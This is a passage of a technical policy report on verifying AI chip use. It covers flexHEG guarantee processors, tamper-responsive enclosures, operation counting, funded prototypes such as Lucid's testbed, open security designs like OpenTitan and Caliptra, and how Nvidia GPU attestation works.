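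Petrie and Aarne consider four existing components that could take on this role: the small processors already on the AI chip, its memory, its network card and a module that manages the server. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processor cores on each GPU. These cores would be hard to tamper with and have access to a lot of information, but they are proprietary, and Nvidia would have to sign any new firmware for them. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card. It handles the data that accelerators in different servers send to each other, and a card from another manufacturer can sometimes replace it. Amazon, for example, was using its own card in its racks of Nvidia chips.

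The secure enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server or a whole rack. If governments only want to verify past use, a tamper-evident casing is enough. Enforcing a promise about future use is harder, since the device must disable the accelerator before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. The casing could contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts through it. Petrie and Aarne give three ways to respond:

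- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip. This would not require changes to the chip itself, so it would suit existing accelerators.
- Antifuses, which are tiny links that connect permanently under high voltage, could disable circuits all over the chip. The chip's designers would have to build them in.
- Nanothermite could burn the critical components.

A large enclosure would be quicker to deploy than one that fits tightly around a chip, but something inside it will eventually break. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure could delay the need to open it.

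The interlock gives the guarantee processor reliable information. It sits on the data path, so all data and instructions have to pass through it to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designer would have to share less about its internal workings.

Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Before a group of devices starts work, someone declares which of them may send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted recipients, generates a random session key, encrypts it for each of them and sends it. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows. Petrie and Aarne point out that because each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, an attacker who compromised one device could read or fake data from every device that sends to it.

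The flexHEG researchers estimate that encrypting all the traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. The interim report had reached a similar figure, citing Wikipedia and the AI model Claude for the number of operations per byte. Part II adds an estimate of 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. The printed calculation mistakenly uses 3,000 gigabytes a second instead of the 128 given elsewhere in the text, but the 0.5% result is correct for 128.

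The last component is the update process. Suppose that five governments, including the US and Malaysia, jointly controlled the devices in the Malaysian data centre, and that any three could approve an update. Each device would compute a fingerprint of the new firmware, count the valid signatures from different authorised governments, and accept the firmware if there were at least three. Part II includes a page of pseudocode for this check, which is the closest it comes to source code. The pseudocode doesn't specify the signature algorithm or check that the new firmware is newer than the old.

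An update could also change who approves later updates. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the accelerator should need a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware version it may run. With a three-month licence, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Owners might want a guarantee that they can always fall back on a version with a minimal set of rules, however strict later updates become. But nobody could then fix a security flaw in that version without the owners' cooperation.

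### A worked example: counting a training run's operations

Part II goes into most detail on how a developer could prove how much computation went into a model. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a verifier adds up the counts from many chips. Petrie and Aarne attach the count to the data instead. Whenever one accelerator sends data to another, the data carries a log of every accelerator that could have contributed to it, with the number of operations each had performed. The procedure has four steps:

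1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its stored data.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for itself and sets its operation count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of it.
4. The interlock at the other end adds any new sources to its own log. For sources that it already lists, it keeps the higher count.

The log keeps a separate entry for each accelerator to prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry uses 16 bytes for the ID and 12 for the count, so a log for a million accelerators would take up about 28 megabytes.

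A developer could try to cheat by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the results as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock would record a fingerprint of all outside data. An auditor would then confirm either that people had produced the data or that it had existed for several months. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. The minimum would be 27 months, because ten runs have only nine gaps between them, but the argument still works.

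The example makes the large assumption that the interlock already has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it runs or estimating the count from its power use, but they don't choose between these methods. Ansari thought performance counters were the weakest option against a determined owner.

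Another difficulty is that an interlock on the network card would miss the data that the 72 Blackwell chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack exchange over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. It could monitor what left the rack but not how the chips inside had worked together. The card might be able to read the accelerators' memory directly, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could fake those readings. Another option is to treat the rack as one big accelerator, but they don't work through the example for that case.

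### What "fully open source" would cover, and when

According to Part I, flexHEG devices must be fully open for everyone to trust them. But each device would contain a commercial accelerator, and Petrie and colleagues don't propose that Nvidia release the design of its GPUs. At most, they suggest encouraging companies to open some existing modules, such as the processor that manages an Nvidia GPU. "Fully" must therefore refer to only part of the device.

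In Part II, Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor would be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that it could be open sourced "without revealing trade secrets". This resembles O'Gara and colleagues' proposed compromise. It should work better here than for the off-switch because the interlock gathers the checks in one place, though someone would still have to rule out other routes into the accelerator.

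Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing physical scans of randomly selected chips with the published design to check that the factory followed it. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which would all run the same instructions. If one produced a different result, the result from the other two would be used.

The quickest ways to deploy flexHEG are the hardest to reconcile with this openness. A firmware update could turn a processor already inside the accelerator into a guarantee processor, but Petrie and Aarne note that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip. A new, open processor would be easier to audit but take longer to build.

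Part I, by Petrie and colleagues, gives a hypothetical account of how flexHEG might come about, in which the design is shared late. Companies first extend confidential computing because customers want better security and export rules encourage it. Governments then make the system mandatory in some data centres. Later, perhaps after a serious incident, the major powers decide they need an agreement on AI. Only then does an effort begin to share the design documents and source code and to go through each design decision with "experts on the other side". The experts also take apart samples of the hardware to check whether they match the documents, and an international body oversees work on a permanent replacement.

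If the first devices were open source, the other side would already have the code. In this account, early devices therefore seem to be at least partly closed, and the open-source requirement seems to apply in full only to the later, internationally approved design. Petrie and colleagues accept that the early system would not be entirely trustworthy. Sharing code only with foreign experts would also not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

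The interim report favoured openness partly because it would let anyone look for vulnerabilities. But if the code stays closed until governments are negotiating, outsiders would start looking only after many data centres had installed the devices. At that point, an update could fix a flaw in the firmware but not one in the enclosure.

The research plans in both parts, however, call for an open design earlier. Part II's second project would produce an open-source guarantee processor that several manufacturers could use, without waiting for a treaty. Part I's first research recommendation is also an open-source processor design, possibly an extension of OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open-source security designs. These passages are consistent with the earlier ones if the processor is open from the beginning and the commercial product around it stays closed until governments ask to see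 it. Neither part states this plan, though it would be reasonable.

One of the proposed checks conflicts with openness no matter when its details are published. It uses a classifier, a program that judges from patterns of use whether a workload breaks the rules. A developer who knew how the classifier worked could adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secrecy makes cheating harder here, but they also note that it would be difficult to keep the classifier secret from a state and that some agreements would depend on an open mechanism. They suggest updating the classifier periodically and running the new version on old logs. This could deter cheating even if every current version were public, because developers could not study future versions in advance.

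For ambitious research, Petrie and Aarne prefer a method that depends less on secrecy. The developer's system would declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample to check the declarations. Storing the records is a problem at scale. They estimate that the records would take up 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000, so the devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

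### Secrecy about tamper-resistant enclosures

The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates the physical security of cryptographic devices on four levels. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the top rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Little was public about how either company's devices resisted tampering, which Petrie and Aarne thought was probably because "security-by-obscurity is commonly practiced in hardware security". They added that attackers have a greater advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

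Keeping enclosure designs secret makes some sense, because an attacker with a drill or a laser who knows where the sensors are can plan a way around them. A good encryption algorithm, by contrast, stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. But Petrie and Aarne were inferring the companies' motives, and ordinary commercial secrecy could explain the silence just as well. They also mention rumours of private US government projects with more advanced defences.

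Because so little is public, outsiders can't tell how much it would cost to break one of these enclosures. Nobody had publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, though researchers had broken an older IBM one. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but still found the cost per device hard to estimate. A treaty could still work if each enclosure were expensive enough to break, because a state would have to break thousands of them.

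It is unclear whether the open-source requirement covers flexHEG's own enclosure. Part I applies the requirement to the devices as a whole, but Part II mentions open source in its plan for the processor and not in its plan for the enclosure. The enclosure plan calls for specific recommendations and for evidence that the design is secure, ideally from a team that tries to break it.

The threat-model appendix gives a strong reason to share the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping to design the enclosure could make it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Other governments would have little chance of noticing the weakness without seeing the design. Yet showing it to them would also show it to the most capable attackers, because the governments inspecting under a treaty would be the same ones that might cheat. An enclosure for international use would therefore have to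 withstand attackers who had read its design, and keeping the design secret could add little protection.

### What is missing

On the six-layer scale, the flexHEG series covers the policy case, the requirements and threat model, and the architecture. Only some parts, such as the update check and the operation log, are specified in enough detail to build. The memo, the interim report and Part II contain no circuit diagrams or hardware code for the guarantee processor or the interlock, and no dimensions, mesh layout or sensor settings for an enclosure. They also contain no measurements of false alarms, lost performance or resistance to attack.

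Most of this material apparently did not exist. Petrie and Aarne describe it as future work for a project costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design the processor, 2 to 10 to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data centres, about 24 for recording what the accelerators compute, and at least 14 for the automatic checks. The interim report mentions an open-source proof of concept in progress, and Part II mentions a prototype that measures power use, but neither report includes test results.

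Chip companies have some of the other missing information. Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details. It also does not publish its engineering timelines, so Petrie and Aarne had to guess that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Allowing for the time that older chips stay useful, they estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the rest in frontier AI development. The 2027 goal therefore depends on firmware updates or add-on components, which they thought could be ready in two to four years if integration was straightforward.

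The threat-model appendix and the four proposed projects set no limit on what researchers should publish. In the appendix, Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack, from firmware bugs to the theft of authorisation keys, and consider how many people might carry them out. A company would probably trust only a few employees with the secret, a state cheating covertly might use hundreds of specialists, and a state openly breaking a treaty might use thousands. Petrie and Aarne don't discuss whether publishing the design would help any of these attackers. They describe the attacks in general terms, so the appendix itself gives an attacker little to use. They mention secrecy once in the project plans, writing that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an attack by a state.

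## What open-source code and working prototypes exist?

Projects that set out to build governance hardware have released very little working code. General security projects have released much more, most notably OpenTitan and Caliptra, open root-of-trust designs that the flexHEG researchers hope to reuse. Start-ups have written software that records how a company trained or ran a model on chips it already owns. Nvidia publishes some attestation code and a monitoring agent as parts of commercial products.

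A hardware team can build a working prototype without publishing anything about it, or promise an open design long before that design exists.

### Grants for flexHEG prototypes

In the second half of 2024, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson ran a grant round to test whether flexHEG was feasible and bring it closer to use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine recommended grants totaling $4.1 million, slightly above the original estimate of $1 million to $4 million.

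The largest single grant, $1,229,000, was for Amodo Design, a British engineering company. Earendil was to receive $1,342,000 across two projects, and TamperSec $461,000. Together, the three companies were to receive about three-quarters of the money. Most of the rest was for universities, including $512,000 for the University of Southern California and $271,000 for Oregon State University. The fund warned that some of the grants might fall through.

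The fund describes every grant as general support and names specific projects only for Earendil (one on security layers, the other on standards infrastructure). The list therefore shows who was to be paid for flexHEG work but little about what they would build. Tallinn also paid for at least one prototype outside this round. Longterm Wiki, which collects data on grants, records $500,000 for Saturn Data in 2024 for prototyping flexHEGs.

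These grants total about $4.6 million, less than half the $10 million that Petrie and Aarne gave as the low end for developing flexHEG. The grants could plausibly pay for prototypes of individual parts, but probably not for a finished processor and enclosure.

Web searches found no public repository of code for flexHEG or from Amodo. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a team could have published its code under another name. Amodo is still active in the field. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton, Amodo's head, urges the British government to invest in verification, starting with help for existing projects.

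### The power-measurement prototype

Petrie and Aarne say a flexHEG prototype already exists. It measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside the chip, so its builders would not have needed Nvidia to change the chip or sign new firmware. It may be the open-source proof of concept that the interim report described as in progress in August 2024, but the descriptions are too short to be sure.

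A device of this kind measures the current flowing to the accelerator and multiplies it by the voltage to get the power. If it does this often enough, the readings form a pattern. During a large training run, for example, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. A chip running a model that answers questions from the public has a less regular workload.

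Petrie and Aarne favor power draw as evidence because it is difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. It can also expose false readings from other sources. If the performance counters show that the chip was idle while the cable was delivering 700 watts, someone has probably tampered with the counters.

But the power reading doesn't identify the model or the data. An owner could also run useless calculations to hide the pattern of a forbidden workload. According to Ansari, nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against this kind of disguise.

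Publishing the full design of a power meter is ordinary outside AI governance. PowerSensor3, by van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, measures the power use of GPUs, and its hardware design, firmware and software are all open. Most of the team work at the Netherlands Institute for Radio Astronomy. They wanted to make scientific computing more energy-efficient, but found that the sensors built into GPUs, and even the best external meters, often lacked the accuracy and time resolution for this. A governance team could start from their design, but it would still have to stop the GPU's owner from tampering with the meter, which isn't a concern when astronomers measure their own GPUs.

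### Lucid's plan for a public attack

The most detailed plan to build and test a complete system is *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing. It describes an 18-month project at an unnamed government-funded research institute. Lucid would add verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, while the institute continued to use them for real work. The equipment would check claims about where the computation ran, how the owner used the chips, and which model was loaded.

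The design uses two of the four components that Petrie and Aarne considered as possible guarantee processors. The first is the module that manages the server, and Lucid would build its own version on an FPGA. This module would start before the rest of the server, check the other components' firmware and sign the power readings. Petrie and Aarne thought it would be easy to replace, but they warned that it is not on the main data path, so an attacker might feed it false readings. The second is a programmable network card, which sits on the path between servers. It would restrict traffic and record statistics about it without keeping the contents.

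A separate computer in the cluster would bring the evidence together in four steps:

1. The operator submits a signed job manifest, which declares the work that the servers are about to do.
2. The computer compares the manifest with the power readings, the network statistics and the attestation reports from the processors and GPUs.
3. It checks whether the work complies with the agreed policy.
4. It issues a signed receipt that is cryptographically linked to the previous one, so that nobody can quietly remove a receipt from the middle of the series.

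Lucid aims to estimate an H100's computation from power readings with an error of 10% or less. That would be enough to show whether a cluster had been busy, but it is imprecise for a legal limit. On a run of 10^26 operations, a 10% error is 10^25 operations, which equals the entire threshold in the EU AI Act. Random errors would partly cancel out across many chips, but errors introduced by a cheating owner would not, because the owner would push them all in the same direction.

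The testing arrangements are more unusual than the equipment. The institute would write its own plan for attacking the system, and Lucid would not review it beforehand. Both would agree on publication rules before testing began and would publish the results even if the system failed. The attackers would try to replace the memory chips that hold the firmware, forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, hide data in permitted traffic and physically tamper with the servers.

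Lucid says that by the end of the project it will have an open-source reference architecture, published formats for the manifests and receipts, and a working implementation of the receipts. It also promises prototypes of the server module and network card, but does not describe these as open source. The reference architecture might include their design files, which would put it at layer 5 of the six-layer scale, or it might only explain how the parts fit together, which would put it at layer 3.

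Lucid acknowledges that sixteen GPUs are far fewer than a frontier developer uses, that nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000, and that the equipment can't detect chips the owner hasn't declared. The company writes that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

The plan also reports some grades from Amodo's *Verification SitRep*, which tracks progress on verifying workloads by recomputing a sample of the declared work. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms, but graded the security of the recomputation servers, the physical security of the data centre and the checks on newly installed network taps as "not on track". Amodo also found that attempts to break recomputation had not started. Lucid has an interest in these findings because it is proposing to fill the gap, but they are consistent with the absence of published test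 results elsewhere in the field.

### Designs and calls for prototypes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) is one of two other proposals that are still designs on paper. It would monitor the connection between a data centre and the internet. A Secure Gateway Device would copy all traffic in and out, compute a cryptographic fingerprint of it and record the time. If a verifier later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads accounted for the traffic. This avoids opening every server. An operator could still train a model without sending anything through the gateway and carry the result out on a hard drive, so someone would also have to check what leaves the building.

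*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explicitly requires physical security. Guards and inspectors would ensure that the monitoring devices were installed and wired correctly, but nobody would have to look inside a chip. The system could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing AI hardware. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The design avoids the hardest parts of flexHEG, the custom processor and the tamper-proof enclosure. It relies more on inspections and physical security, two areas where Amodo reportedly found too little progress.

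Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants discussed a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth building. The specifics were still to come. Cankaya attributes the slow progress on AI verification to a lack of coordination, since influential people had noticed the problem but had not met to agree on the next steps and decide who would do what.

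Location checks are further along as an idea than as public code. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced funding for a comprehensive prototype of the timing method that Brass and Aarne had recommended. The winning team would set up landmark servers and a secure way for them to communicate with leading Nvidia GPUs. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* also asked for work on offline licences, ways to verify how many chips are connected at high speed, and verifiable claims about workloads. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting experiment is a working proof of concept for one part of a location check, since it helps show that the right GPU is answering. Lucid says it is also developing location verification.

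### Software that records how a model was trained

Two start-ups have written tools that use confidential computing to document a training run. Mithril Security, which took part in the November 2023 demonstration with the Future of Life Institute, has published the code for its tool, AICert, on GitHub. EQTY Lab has described its approach, Verifiable Compute, in a white paper.

In EQTY's version, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, keys inside the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the computer loads when it starts. A temporary session key signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check the signatures and see which software processed which data. The record is hard to fake because the hardware keys are stored in secure memory on the chips.

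In this form, the auditor has to see the developer's code and data. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to avoid that. Software inside the protected environment could check the workload and use the session key to sign a certificate stating only that the workload had passed. Developers could also be limited to a set of approved commands that doesn't allow forbidden workloads, or they could make narrow claims for the software to verify. Petrie and Aarne consider confidential computing a good place to develop such checks before moving them to dedicated hardware.

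The tools are limited as a means of enforcement because a developer who doesn't want a record of a training run can use other software. Scale was also limited in April 2025, when Nvidia's early version of confidential computing supported only one server at a time, typically with eight GPUs. Nvidia also did not claim that its protections would resist sophisticated physical tampering.

In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker concerned with regulating health technology said that EQTY had completed a project with Nvidia and Intel to embed its software on both companies' next generation of chips. It is unclear whether "embed" means building something into the circuits. Petrie and Aarne class EQTY's approach as a software modification that uses the chips' existing security features, which would not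 require EQTY to put anything into the circuits. The talk is only second-hand evidence for the partnership, and it doesn't show that outsiders can obtain the code.

Lucid Computing already has a product in this category, the AI Passport, which combines a report signed by the hardware with a fingerprint of the exact code that was running. The company's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists four supported technologies, two from Intel and one each from AMD and Amazon. All four protect work on ordinary processors or cloud servers but do not themselves cover the GPU. The planned testbed would add GPU attestation.

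Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how customers can check the result themselves by downloading the evidence, including the original signed report and the certificates that link the chip's key to its manufacturer. They can then check an AMD report, for instance, with a service that AMD runs. Downloading the evidence through Lucid's API requires an API key, so only customers and people they share the file with can do this. The check also covers only the signature. A fingerprint proves that the code was the same as another copy, but someone who has never seen that copy still doesn't know what the code does.

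### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Petrie and Aarne expect designers of a guarantee processor to start from existing work. They name OpenTitan, Caliptra and the TROPIC01 chip as open-source alternatives to closed security processors such as the Intel Management Engine. Intel keeps the Management Engine's design secret and obfuscated. It uses the processor for anti-theft protection and for licensing chip features, which is close to what a governance mechanism would do.

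Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project, and other partners to build a security chip that anyone could inspect. zeroRISC, a company that builds on the design, quotes lowRISC's chief executive Gavin Ferris calling the result the first commercial-quality open-source chip in the world. Both organisations have a stake in the project, but anyone can easily confirm that the hardware code and firmware are in a public repository under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits anyone to change them and sell the result.

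AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, which, like OpenTitan, is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenTitan began as a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that designers can build into a larger data-centre chip, such as a processor or GPU. Caliptra would therefore suit an AI accelerator better, and Nvidia, the leading accelerator company, already knows the design. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains either one.

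lowRISC has also released a larger design that shows how much an outsider can do with open hardware. lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI* describes a small protected computer that a chip designer could adapt for tasks such as managing passwords. (CHERI is a technique for making the hardware check that a program only reads and writes the memory it is allowed to.) The second version added a source of randomness, a block that verifies the firmware at start-up and a read-only memory to hold the start-up code. Anyone with a particular FPGA board, the Genesys 2, can load the design onto it by following the instructions on GitHub. Nobody has to pay a factory to make a chip first.

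No outside group appears to have published a test of any of the governance prototypes.

| Project | Who is behind it | Hardware needed | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made for AI governance** | | | |
| Power-measurement prototype | FlexHEG researchers | An external meter and an accelerator | Short descriptions; searches found no code |
| Verification testbed | Lucid | 16 H100s, an FPGA module, a programmable network card | Plan; open-source architecture announced |
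| Secure Gateway Device | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* | Network taps | Schematic design |
| **Records of training or use** | | | |
| AICert | Mithril Security | A server with security hardware | Code and documentation |
| Verifiable Compute | EQTY Lab | A processor and GPU with confidential computing | White paper |
| AI Passport | Lucid | Intel, AMD or Amazon confidential computing | Documentation; evidence files for customers |
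| **General components** | | | |
| OpenTitan | lowRISC, Google and partners | An FPGA board or manufactured chip | Hardware code and firmware, Apache 2.0 |
| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | A larger chip to contain it, or an FPGA | Hardware code and firmware, Apache 2.0 |
| Secure enclave with CHERI | lowRISC | A Genesys 2 FPGA board | Design and build instructions |
| PowerSensor3 | Van der Vlugt and colleagues | The sensor itself and a GPU system | Hardware design, firmware and software |

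### What an engineer could rebuild

The flexHEG reports don't include enough detail to reproduce the power-measurement prototype. They give the policy case, describe the attackers in general terms, and explain that the device sits outside the accelerator and takes high-resolution readings. They don't specify how often the prototype takes a reading, where the sensor goes or how the software turns a power trace into a claim about the workload. An engineer could build something similar with PowerSensor3, but would have to work out those details independently.

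Those details affect the result, because a meter on the cable to a whole server would mix the power used by eight GPUs with that of the fans and processors, while a meter on each GPU would be more precise but take more work to install. She could not compare her results with the original either, without its code, recordings or a published error rate. The prototype therefore reaches layer 3 of the scale only in outline. Petrie and Aarne cite it as an example of a component that someone could add to existing hardware, and a short description is enough for that purpose.

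With OpenTitan, the same engineer could get much further. She could read documentation of the chip's purpose, security requirements and architecture, as well as the code for its circuits and firmware. She could also run the design on an FPGA, change it and rerun the project's tests. zeroRISC says OpenTitan includes commercial-grade design verification and tests of the whole chip. These tests show whether the circuits behave as the designers intended, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone with a laser could extract the chip's keys.

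A manufactured OpenTitan chip cannot be reproduced exactly from the public files. Some parts, such as the sensors that detect voltage changes, depend on a chip factory's confidential technology, and the files contain only models of them. A company that wanted to manufacture the chip would have to supply its own versions. An auditor would want to see these sensors because they help defend the chip against voltage glitching.

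OpenTitan would provide only the starting point for a guarantee processor. A root of trust already covers a good part of what Petrie and Aarne say the processor needs: checking firmware at start-up, refusing older versions, generating random numbers and handling public-key cryptography. zeroRISC has also worked on another item on their list, start-up checks for OpenTitan that a future quantum computer could not break. But the guarantee processor must also store months of logs and have enough computing power to recheck part of a Blackwell chip's work. If it is on the network card, it must also read the accelerator's memory and control encryption at 800 gigabits a second or more. A root of trust doesn't need these capabilities because it mainly checks signatures and protects keys.

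Petrie and Aarne suggested starting work on the processor by surveying open designs such as OpenTitan. For early experiments, they proposed using ordinary programmable network cards or FPGAs and leaving the security requirements until later. An engineer could therefore start on the logic with existing equipment and code. However, an outsider can't design the circuits between a security block and a commercial accelerator without information from the accelerator's manufacturer.

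## How does GPU attestation work, and which parts are proprietary?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already contain a root of trust and can sign reports about their own firmware and settings. Nvidia built this feature for confidential computing, so that a cloud customer could check a GPU before sending it private data. Like the customer, an export-control office would distrust whoever has the machine, but a smuggler would prefer to skip the check that the customer wants.

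Nvidia publishes nearly everything a customer needs to check an attestation report, but very little about the firmware and circuits that produce it. The Nvidia Attestation Suite consists of three online services. The Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) verifies reports, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service supplies reference values, and a third service shows whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. NRAS became generally available in July 2023 with support for the H100, according to Nvidia's release notes. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool for data centres, also sends its evidence to NRAS.

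### From the factory to a verdict

Suppose an American official wants to check one H100 in the Malaysian data centre. Attestation starts at the factory, where Nvidia fuses a secret identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this key can be traced back to Nvidia.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key. Five certificates connect that key to Nvidia: one each for the attestation key, the identity key, Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The GPU supplies the certificates for its own two keys, and the driver on the host computer supplies the rest. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the driver could substitute a false root and chain.

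Outsiders can inspect the certificates but not how Nvidia generates and installs the keys, so they can't tell whether Nvidia keeps copies, which would let it sign reports for a GPU it didn't have. In the terms of use for its free attestation services, Nvidia (2025) writes that it collects a GPU's "device unique identity key pair", which would include the private key. In its introduction to NRAS, however, Nvidia mentions only the device's identity and certificates. The terms are probably just loosely worded, since a private key that left the chip would defeat the purpose of fusing it in.

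When the GPU powers on, a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from permanent code inside the chip. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps, down to the meaning of individual bits in the messages. The driver tells the FSP where to find the next piece of firmware and sends a SHA-384 fingerprint, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the GPU's main management firmware.

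A public key that arrives with the firmware proves little on its own, because an attacker could send malicious firmware with a matching key. The FSP must have some way to check that the key is Nvidia's, presumably using a fingerprint stored in the chip, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe this step.

The GPU also measures itself. Nvidia lists six kinds of measurement:

- fixed hardware settings
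- the firmware in the GPU's flash memory, known as the VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after start-up
- settings that can change while the GPU runs
- code that the driver loads onto the GPU
- "signed opaque data", which Nvidia describes as proprietary

The GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, so it would have a different key if it started with different versions of that firmware.

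The official's software sends a nonce, which the GPU must include in its reply so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The host software requests the report from the driver, which requests it from the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe the report as containing up to 64 measurements and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. It uses a message format from SPDM 1.1, a public standard that devices use to identify themselves to each other.

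Nvidia publishes the code for collecting and checking reports, mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has kept this code up to date and released version 1.2.0 of its newer toolkit in March 2026.

The verifier checks the certificates and the report's signature. It then reads the version numbers, downloads the matching reference manifests for the driver and the VBIOS, confirms that Nvidia signed them, and compares the report's measurements with them one by one. Some settings legitimately differ between machines, so they have no single correct value. *TPM Reference Measurements* says that, for its networking systems, Nvidia publishes only the values that are the same on every machine.

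If the official uses NRAS, Nvidia's server does the comparison and returns a signed token. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include an overall true or false result and separate results for individual checks. Nvidia writes that NRAS runs in a protected, attested environment, so a customer might in principle check the service as well as the GPU. But the service's source code is not among the tools in Nvidia's public repository, so she would have the program's fingerprint without being able to read its code.

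After a GPU passes attestation, the customer's software still has to switch it to a "ready" state. The Greek security company CENSUS tested an H100 on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) and found that, after a restart, the GPU would not run confidential workloads until the software had made this switch. This protects customers from accidentally using an unchecked GPU. It does little against owners who don't want their GPUs checked, because they can turn confidential mode off altogether.

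| Step | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia installs the keys | The certificates and the order in which they vouch for each other | How Nvidia generates and installs the keys, and whether it keeps copies |
| The GPU starts up and measures itself | The start-up sequence, some message formats and algorithms, the kinds of measurement | The firmware source, the chip design, the exact method behind each measurement |
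| The GPU signs the report | The report format and the certificates for checking it | The code and circuits that sign it |
| The host collects the report | Nvidia's collection tools and kernel driver, with source code | Other driver software, including the part that CUDA programs use |
| The verifier compares the values | The local verifier's code, the manifest format, the reference values | The source and build process behind those values |
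| NRAS returns a verdict | How to use the service and read its tokens | The service's own code |

On the six-layer scale, the verifier's tools reach layer 5 because anyone can read and change their code. The GPU's firmware reaches only parts of layers 3 and 4.

### What a matching fingerprint proves

Attestation can detect altered firmware. Suppose Nvidia releases GPU firmware whose fingerprint begins 7c1e and publishes that fingerprint as the reference value. The Malaysian owner then alters the firmware so that the GPU will answer location checks for a smuggled chip. The altered file's fingerprint begins 04b9, so it doesn't match the reference value and the check fails. The GPU would probably have refused to load the file anyway, because the file lacks a valid signature from Nvidia.

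Suppose a government orders Nvidia to add a hidden function to its GPU firmware that sends out a list of the customer's jobs. Nvidia compiles and signs the new release and publishes its fingerprint, which begins 93d2. The GPU runs the release and reports the same fingerprint.

| Firmware on the GPU | The GPU reports | Reference value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, as Nvidia built it | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Pass |
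| First release, altered by the owner | 04b9… | 7c1e… | Fail |
| New release, with the hidden function | 93d2… | 93d2… | Pass |

The pass in the last row is correct because the GPU reported the firmware that its manufacturer had approved, which is all that attestation tests. Firmware with an accidental security flaw would also pass until Nvidia withdrew it.

The American official in the example mostly worries about the owner, whose changes would cause a mismatch. A Malaysian official might instead worry about Nvidia or the American government, and a match would not ease that worry.

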